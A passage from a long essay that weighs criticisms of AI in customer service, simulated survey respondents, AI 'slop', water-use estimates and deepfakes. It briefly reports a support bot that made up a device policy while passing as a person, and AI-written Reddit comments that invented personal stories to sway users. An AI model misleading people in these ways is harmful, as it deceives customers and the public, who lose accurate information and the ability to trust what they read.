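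The second case involved Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere. In April 2025 users found that switching between computers logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a security feature. Sam was an AI bot and had made the policy up. A company representative corrected the reply on Reddit about three hours later and said the company was checking whether a security update had caused the logouts, but by then users were announcing that they had cancelled. In *A customer support AI went rogue*, Goldman (2025) quotes Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's former chief decision scientist, as saying the company should have told users that Sam wasn't a person.

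These cases became famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate an error rate. But they show a kind of harm that deflection rates and satisfaction scores can miss. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the bot when he bought his tickets, so he could have given the chat a high rating.

Some companies have since moved back towards human agents. The payments company Klarna had boasted that its chatbot did the work of 700 agents, but by May 2025 it was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person, according to Fortune (2025). Commonwealth Bank in Australia cut 45 service jobs in favour of an AI voice system the same year, then reversed the decision within weeks and apologised, as Neely (2026) notes in *Where a no gets decided (Customer service)*. Klarna's chief executive has described human service as a "VIP" offering, which led ITPro to worry that customers may end up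 paying extra to talk to someone. That would make human agents the luxury, nearly the opposite of what Wang predicts.

### Simulated customers

Hurst's USAA column began by criticizing Aaru, a startup that had just raised $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Aaru sells simulated customers, AI programs that answer research questions in place of real people. According to the Wall Street Journal article Hurst quoted, Aaru builds profiles from demographic and psychological data and has thousands of AI agents respond as people with those profiles would. Clients use the results for product development, pricing, finding new customers and political polling.

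Hurst called these "fake people" and thought talking to real customers would be cheaper and better. He too has a financial interest, since he sells that kind of research, and he joked that nobody had given him $50 million for it.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such simulations work. The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, to show how consistent their own answers were. On a large social survey, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. Simulations given only demographic details scored about 71% on the same measure.

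In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT take on the characteristics of real respondents to American election surveys and rate social and political groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied too little. When the researchers analysed how traits such as age or party related to the ratings, 48% of the relationships differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these differing relationships pointed in the opposite direction. A company using this method might get a satisfactory overall average but could be badly misled about which customers would dislike a change.

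Both studies used older models, and newer ones may do better. Calling a simulation "fake" isn't a sufficient objection, because one built on long interviews with real people can predict much of what they will answer, though someone still has to conduct the interviews.

Hurst could make a stronger objection from his own method, which is to watch what people do. Aaru replaces surveys and focus groups, in which people say what they think. USAA's problem was that the phone number in its message didn't match any number on the website or the card. A simulated customer could notice that only if someone gave it all three to compare, and anyone who thought to do that would probably have found the problem already.

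### Using AI, choosing it and preferring it

Many people do want AI, if Hurst's question is taken literally. In a post that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted, the writer Anil Dash pointed out that AI apps were at the top of virtually every app store nearly every day because individuals chose to download them. Even some of Hurst's listeners had found uses for AI. During the episode, one wrote that a chatbot had answered a hard question about HTML after a search engine failed. Another, who wrote the minutes for a municipal board, found Zoom's automatic transcripts "hugely helpful" but didn't think AI was worth keeping around.

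Dash also accepted that much of AI's adoption might come from default bundling, where a company adds AI to something people already use. Figures on use often combine this with use that people chose. *One in Three Consumers Have Used AI Agents for Customer Service* (Kihlström, 2026) reports a survey from Capacity, which sells AI for customer support. Someone who calls an airline and gets a bot has used AI for customer service, whether or not they wanted to.

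Use at work is similarly hard to interpret, because some employees who use AI find it useful and some have been told to use it. Gallup (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, while 16% used it every day. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In a 2024 survey by the Upwork Research Institute, which Hurst's notes quote through Cory Doctorow, 85% of companies required or strongly encouraged workers to use AI, and 77% of workers said it made them less productive.

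Hurst's strongest figures come from surveys that ask people what they prefer. *AI Agents should not be used as customer service* (2026) cites a survey of 1,011 American consumers in which 93.4% preferred a human to an AI agent. But a question like that leaves out waiting time, and someone who would rather talk to a person may still choose a bot at midnight over 45 minutes on hold.

Two other figures that Neely cites are more informative. Gartner found that 87% of customers think a company that uses AI has to let them get through to a human. When Alchemer ran its own survey, 44% said that AI had made this more difficult for them. An advocacy group compiled both figures, and Neely advises reading them as campaign material. But customers could hold the first view and still use a bot for simple things, and the second figure is based on what people say has happened to them.

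The general public is also wary of AI. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, though people can believe that and still use a chatbot every day.

Agarwal and Sen's search experiment comes closest to showing what people do when they have a choice. Participants tolerated AI summaries above the links, but many avoided a fully conversational search. Customer service seems to follow the same pattern. People accept AI, and often seek it out, when they can ignore it or go elsewhere, but they resist it when it replaces something they relied on. Hurst is therefore right about the USAA bot and LinkedIn's setting, but wrong to suggest that there might be no demand for AI.

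### Has the bubble popped?

In September 2024, Hurst predicted that the AI bubble would pop. He cited doubts in a Goldman Sachs report that AI spending would pay off. An $8.2 million investment led by Andreessen Horowitz in software for summarising vets' appointments reminded him of Pets.com, the online pet shop that became a symbol of the dotcom crash.

He was less consistent about when it would happen. In the show notes he saw "signs of impending collapse", but in the newsletter he wrote that no one knew when it would come. A year later, Kahn (2025) wrote in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?* that mounting data suggested it might be.

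The collapse wasn't impending. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. It also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. In December Fortune reported that the company's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A crash is still possible, but a prediction without a date can't be proved wrong until the boom has lasted too long for anyone to call it a bubble.

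Even a crash wouldn't show that no one wanted AI. Pets.com failed, but people later bought plenty of pet food online. Investors can lose money on something popular if they pay too much for it or if the companies charge too little.

The AI bubble is relevant to demand because of price. One of Hurst's listeners argued during the episode that AI companies were running at huge losses because customers wouldn't pay the full cost of the work. OpenAI's loss doesn't prove this, since part of it comes from developing future models. Its revenue shows that many people and businesses will pay something for AI, but not how many would keep paying if prices covered all its costs.

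## Does AI-generated content pollute the internet?

AI-generated content online is harder to avoid than a product like a $10,000 basketball hoop, which people can refuse to buy. Hurst calls most of this content AI slop, a term for low-quality material that people publish in bulk and that usually nobody asked for or checked. In 2023 he played bad AI songs on the radio. By late 2025 he was comparing AI-generated content to plastic pollution and warning that it could damage people's ability to think.

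Definitions of slop differ on whether the material must be unreviewed, which matters for Hurst's examples. The programmer Willison, in *41 posts tagged "slop"*, reserves the word for AI content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". One of his cases is a summer reading list that the Chicago Sun-Times printed in May 2025, which credited real authors with books that don't exist. The newspaper had bought the section from another company, and nobody at the newspaper's owner had reviewed it. Merriam-Webster, which chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025, mentions low quality and large quantity but not review.

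### From bad songs to the "cesspool internet"

In *Our AI-generated future*, Hurst (2023) presented samples of "AI-extruded text and music". One was Nothing Forever, an endless AI-generated imitation of the sitcom Seinfeld. Others came from MusicLM, Google's text-to-music system, and Soundraw, which offered a tune labelled "Romantic, Sentimental, Sexy, Smooth, 100 BPM". One listener expected such trash to fail because nobody would tune in. Another thought it was in its infancy and would get really good, and that it would find an audience because masses of people will listen to anything.

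By July 2024 the subject had become the internet as a whole. The notes to *Generative AI and the "cesspool internet"* (Hurst, 2024), an interview with Jason Koebler of 404 Media, compare the online future to a dying, decaying mall. They attribute this decline to both the spread of generative AI and the absence of effective content moderation. Hurst replied "Exactly right" when a listener suggested in the chat that Facebook had started out bad and kept getting worse.

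In January 2025, Hurst and WFMU's station manager, Ken Freedman, spent an hour listening to AI audio. The notes to *Ken Freedman and Mark Hurst listen to AI* (Hurst, 2025) list a song called "I Love Pushin' People Over in the Supermarket" and a "podcast" about WFMU made with NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into a conversation between two artificial hosts. In *Our nightmare world of AI slop* (Creative Good, 2025), Hurst wrote that the supermarket song had "a kind of absurd charm". But he thought the vast majority of AI-generated material was worthless at best, and at worst harmful because of the energy and water it used.

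Hurst made a bigger exception for "The Momus from Mnezhige Thistle", which Henry Lowengard built with AI under the band name Large Language. He compared it to an abstract impressionist painting and voted for it as a creative, and good, use of AI. Lowengard said in the chat that he used GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that mostly ignored his instructions, and that he liked to "work up and produce" its strangest output. Hurst and Freedman concluded that "AI is good for some things."

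### The comparison with plastic

Two new products prompted Hurst's best-known version of the argument. OpenAI had released Sora 2, which makes videos from short written descriptions, and an app for sharing them. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a similar feed of short AI-generated videos. In *Generative AI is the new plastic*, published that October, Hurst wrote that a new kind of pollution was about to flood people's feeds.

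Hurst compared digital data to plastic. People can mould plastic into any shape and use it in place of nearly any other material, and he argued that digital data can similarly take any form "with no requirement for truth, authenticity, or meaning". Both are cheap to produce in bulk, and their producers leave the cleanup to somebody else. He thought AI could do more harm than plastic because its pollution "isn't in the groundwater, or even in our guts; it's in our minds". He repeated his 2023 view that AI is like spackle, harmless when people use it sparingly, and complained that nobody was doing so.

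Hurst quoted an essay in the magazine n+1 that called AI-made material "a single-use plastic of the mind". *Digital plastic*, by the education writer Furze, had made the same comparison in 2023. Furze imagined a future archaeologist digging through old data and finding a layer from the 2020s made of mass-produced, synthetic material that hardly degrades. He also worried that AI models trained on such material would get worse, an effect called model collapse. So far, models have improved enormously even as AI text has spread across the web. Their developers have evidently found ways to deal with the problem.

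The comparison with pollution is weakest on removal. A website can delete a video in a second or stop recommending it, whereas nobody can remove all the plastic from the Pacific. It is harder to know which material to remove. In a September 2024 column, Creative Good cited WordFreq, a project that tracked how often people used particular words online. Its creator stopped updating it because he didn't think anyone had reliable information about how humans had used language since 2021. The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld had to pause submissions because it was receiving so many ChatGPT stories, which its editors had to identify before they could discard them.

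Software developers have the same problem. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used program curl, as saying in May 2025 that a flood of AI-written security reports was effectively an attack on the project. Stenberg also said that no report made with AI help had been valid. Later that year, he praised a batch of AI-assisted reports that led to real fixes. AI could help find bugs, but only some of the people using it had checked the results.

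Sora, one of the two products that alarmed Hurst, has already closed. It had been using a lot of scarce computing power when OpenAI announced its end in March 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The company wanted to concentrate its money and chips on fewer products and prioritize business customers. The website and app shut on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, and the version for outside developers was due to follow in September.

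Hurst had hoped the "slop factories" would close when the AI bubble popped, but OpenAI closed Sora during the boom, partly because it had more profitable uses for the computers. That suggests making video for everybody cost OpenAI more than the comparison with plastic implies.

Meta, by contrast, was still expanding Vibes in early 2026. It tested the feed as a separate app and reported that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app had tripled in a year. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* pointed out that some rise was inevitable, because Vibes had launched only in September 2025 and people had no simple way to make such videos a year earlier. An undated Meta help page describes Vibes apps and websites that aren't yet available everywhere.

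### The UCLA textbook

Hurst opened his January 2025 column with a textbook for a comparative literature course at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Its cover read "Of Nerniacular Latin to an Evoolitun on Nance Langusages". Hurst wrote that the class would use "all AI-generated materials".

The professor, Zrinka Stahuljak, had taught the course since 2017. LAist's *Instead of banning AI, this UCLA literature class embraces it* describes how she gave her notes, slides and recorded lectures to Elizabeth Landers, a doctoral student. Landers and her colleagues wrote a detailed outline, used a platform called Kudu to generate the text from that material, and gave the result to Stahuljak and another historian for careful review. Landers said the team had put "hundreds and hundreds of hours" into the course.

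The book cost $25, which Stahuljak contrasted with $250 for a traditional textbook. Some students liked listening to it as a podcast while they walked across campus, while others preferred to read it and draw their own conclusions.

The book isn't slop by Willison's definition, because the professor requested it and people reviewed it. The cover is harder to defend. Landers told Inside Higher Ed that the garbled words were "an intentional artistic choice" meant to make students question their assumptions about language and historical truth, and Brenner (2024), in *Comparative lit class will be first in Humanities to use UCLA-developed AI*, gave the same explanation on the university's behalf. Even if that is true, garbled text was a poor way to introduce a book whose readers would already wonder whether anyone had checked it.

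Stahuljak later said that "engagement went up" compared with classes that didn't use the book. Landymore, in *Professor Says Her Garbled AI Textbook Was a Huge Success*, was unconvinced and called the experiment "error-ridden", but the only errors he quoted were from the cover. The education researcher Downes noted that critics' fears about fabrications and weaker critical thinking were speculative here. Stahuljak's claim is also only her impression, and nobody has published a comparison of what students learned with and without the book. It therefore remains a plausible use of AI, and Hurst based his judgment of it largely on the cover.

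### Half a litre of water per email

One listener to the January 2025 episode asked how much electricity and water it took to make a song like those on the show. Hurst answered in that week's column with a Washington Post figure that writing a 100-word email with ChatGPT uses half a litre of water. He added that if one in ten working Americans generated one email a week, the water used would equal Rhode Island's use for a day and a half.

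The second claim can't be right as Hurst stated it. One in ten American workers is about 16 million people, so one week's emails would take 8 million litres of water. That is about seven litres for each of Rhode Island's roughly 1.1 million residents, or about one toilet flush. The Post's comparison covered a year of weekly emails and counted only household water. Hurst left out the year, which makes the water use sound 52 times larger than it was.

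The half-litre was an estimate that the Post made with researchers at the University of California, Riverside. The researchers assumed that GPT-4 needed 0.14 kilowatt-hours of electricity to write the email, and counted both the water that cools the data centre and the water that power stations use to make the electricity.

Google published a much lower figure in August 2025, based on measurements of its own machines. The median text request to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. The Post's figure for an email was roughly 2,000 times as much water.

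Google's figure leaves out the water used at power stations, but this explains little of the gap between the two figures. At the Post's rate of about 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, which includes water used at power stations, Google's median request would still use less than one millilitre. Nearly all of the gap comes from the Post's estimate of electricity use, which was almost 600 times higher than Google's.

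Some of that may be real progress, since Google said the energy for a median request had fallen 33-fold in a year. Some of it may come from comparing different tasks, because a median request could be much shorter than an email. Google also chose to leave the training of its models out of its measurements.

Hurst used the best-known figure available when he wrote, but an AI-written email is now a bad example of waste. His wider worry about resources doesn't depend on that example. Generating video takes far more computing than generating a short text, and a data centre in a dry region can strain the local water supply even if each request needs only a few drops.

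### How much there is, and how much people see

The best recent estimate is that between 22.9% and 24.4% of the web pages that automated programs can collect contained AI-generated text in August 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the source of this estimate, also finds that the share is growing faster each year.

Such estimates depend on detectors, programs that guess whether AI wrote a text. Detectors sometimes mistake human writing for AI text, and vice versa. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would report 5% AI text on a web that had none. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used an open detector from the company Pangram and corrected for both kinds of mistake. The correction was important because the raw results showed a good deal of AI text even before commercial language models existed.

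The figure covers text that people wrote and then edited with AI, as well as text that AI wrote entirely. It doesn't measure quality, since it includes carefully checked AI translations and excludes worthless pages written by people. It also gives a page that nobody visits the same weight as a popular one, so it can't show that a quarter of what people read is AI-generated.

Books allow a better comparison, because they have sales figures. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites figures showing that monthly book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the titles released in 2025 contained AI text. But according to the paper, the accuracy of detectors varies sharply with how the text was produced.

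*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) matched 14,419 self-published genre novels with Amazon sales records. Books in which a detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of sales. On average, each sold about half as many copies as a book with no detected AI text. They made up only 10% of the best-selling 5% of titles, although that share had been rising.

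Readers do buy AI-written novels, though less often than authors publish them, so the listener who expected nobody to tune in was wrong, at least about novels. None of these books disclosed the use of AI, so it is hard to say whether their readers would have minded.

The evidence for video is rougher. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that four of the top ten YouTube channels in the May 2025 subscriber rankings used AI-generated material in every video. Some of those channels showed signs of artificially inflated growth and views, so we can't infer from the ranking how many people were watching. YouTube changed its guidelines that July to better identify mass-produced and repetitive videos.

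Some people evidently enjoy AI-generated content. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) suggests that AI videos may work as "digital kitsch", with bright colours and fast cuts that are difficult to look away from. Hurst's example of donuts on Broadway applies here too. A feed that promotes whatever people watch longest will promote these videos whether or not viewers are glad they watched them.

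### Junk before AI

The journalist Postrel, in *AI Slop and Human Play*, is much less worried. She receives plenty of dull press releases and can hardly tell which ones AI wrote, because neither kind is tailored to her interests. She compares slop with spam, which threatened to make email nearly useless around 2000 until filters could recognise it. She expects an AI agent to filter slop in the same way.

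Spammers never stopped, but most people still rarely see spam, so a huge amount of junk needn't ruin what reaches the reader. Slop is harder to filter than spam, because the filter would have to identify which articles are worth reading, and AI use alone is a poor guide to that.

Kyle Kingsbury, whom Willison quotes, helps run an online forum where AI programs submit plausible applications for accounts. He wrote that each wrong decision cuts a real person off from a community. He didn't have the time or energy to keep screening out the AI applications.

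Postrel's other argument is that cheap tools let more people make things. The writer Greg Beato used several AI programs to make music videos about two robots who want to be famous on YouTube. He wrote most of the lyrics, learned video editing along the way, and joked that his next effort would be "a higher quality of slop". Daniel Golliher, who teaches people about New York politics, needed hardly any programming skill to build a simulator that shows how limits on rent increases affect different buildings.

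As with Lowengard's song, each creator in these cases had something particular in mind and threw away or fixed what didn't suit it. Hurst would probably like some of the results, so he and Postrel disagree less about what AI can do than about how much of its output people select and fix this way.

Postrel also praises Locunity, a startup that turns recordings of public meetings into local news. This is a harder case. Many towns have lost their newspapers, so an AI report on the zoning board may be the only one. But Locunity plans to start with AI-only coverage and add a human reporter once an area has enough subscribers. Until then, readers who weren't at the meeting could not easily notice a mistake.

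### When people stop believing real footage

Hurst's most serious charge is that AI-generated video could undermine evidence in court. One Sora 2 video that troubled him showed OpenAI's Sam Altman shoplifting. Hurst warned that courts might convict innocent people because of faked video, or that guilty people might go free despite real footage "because no one believes anything any more".

Both sides of this have already come up in American civil cases. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance system might be fakes, and the judge refused to let Musk avoid questions on that basis. In September 2025 a California judge threw out a housing lawsuit after finding that a video of a supposed witness was AI-generated. Courts can question witnesses and ask where a recording came from, but someone scrolling through a feed usually can't.

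Several experiments have tested how fakes affect people's trust. For *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a faked video of Barack Obama. The fake was more likely to leave people uncertain than to deceive them, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warning people about deepfakes didn't help them spot manipulated political videos but did make them more likely to think that real ones were fake. This supports Hurst's fear but also creates a problem for him, since a column predicting that nobody will believe anything is itself such a warning.

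The evidence on guilty people who dismiss real evidence as fake is more reassuring. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans about real political scandals. A politician who dismissed the story as false won back some support among participants who had read about the scandal, but the same denial mostly failed with those who had seen it on video. These experiments came before anyone with a phone could make a convincing video in a minute, so the result may not last.

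Text alone can deceive in a similar way. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. Through one account, they posed as a man whose wife's parents had emigrated from El Salvador and used this invented family to argue about immigration. Willison found it abhorrent that a fake personal story might have shaped his opinions. People who learn of such experiments have reason to doubt strangers' stories, even true ones.

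In December 2026 Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook users must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and that it would limit the reach of unlabelled posts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, questioned whether Meta would enforce the rule effectively. If it does, fewer people will mistake fakes for real events. The rule offers less help to someone who has filmed a real crime, because a missing label doesn't prove that the footage is real. Meta could have failed to catch a fake.
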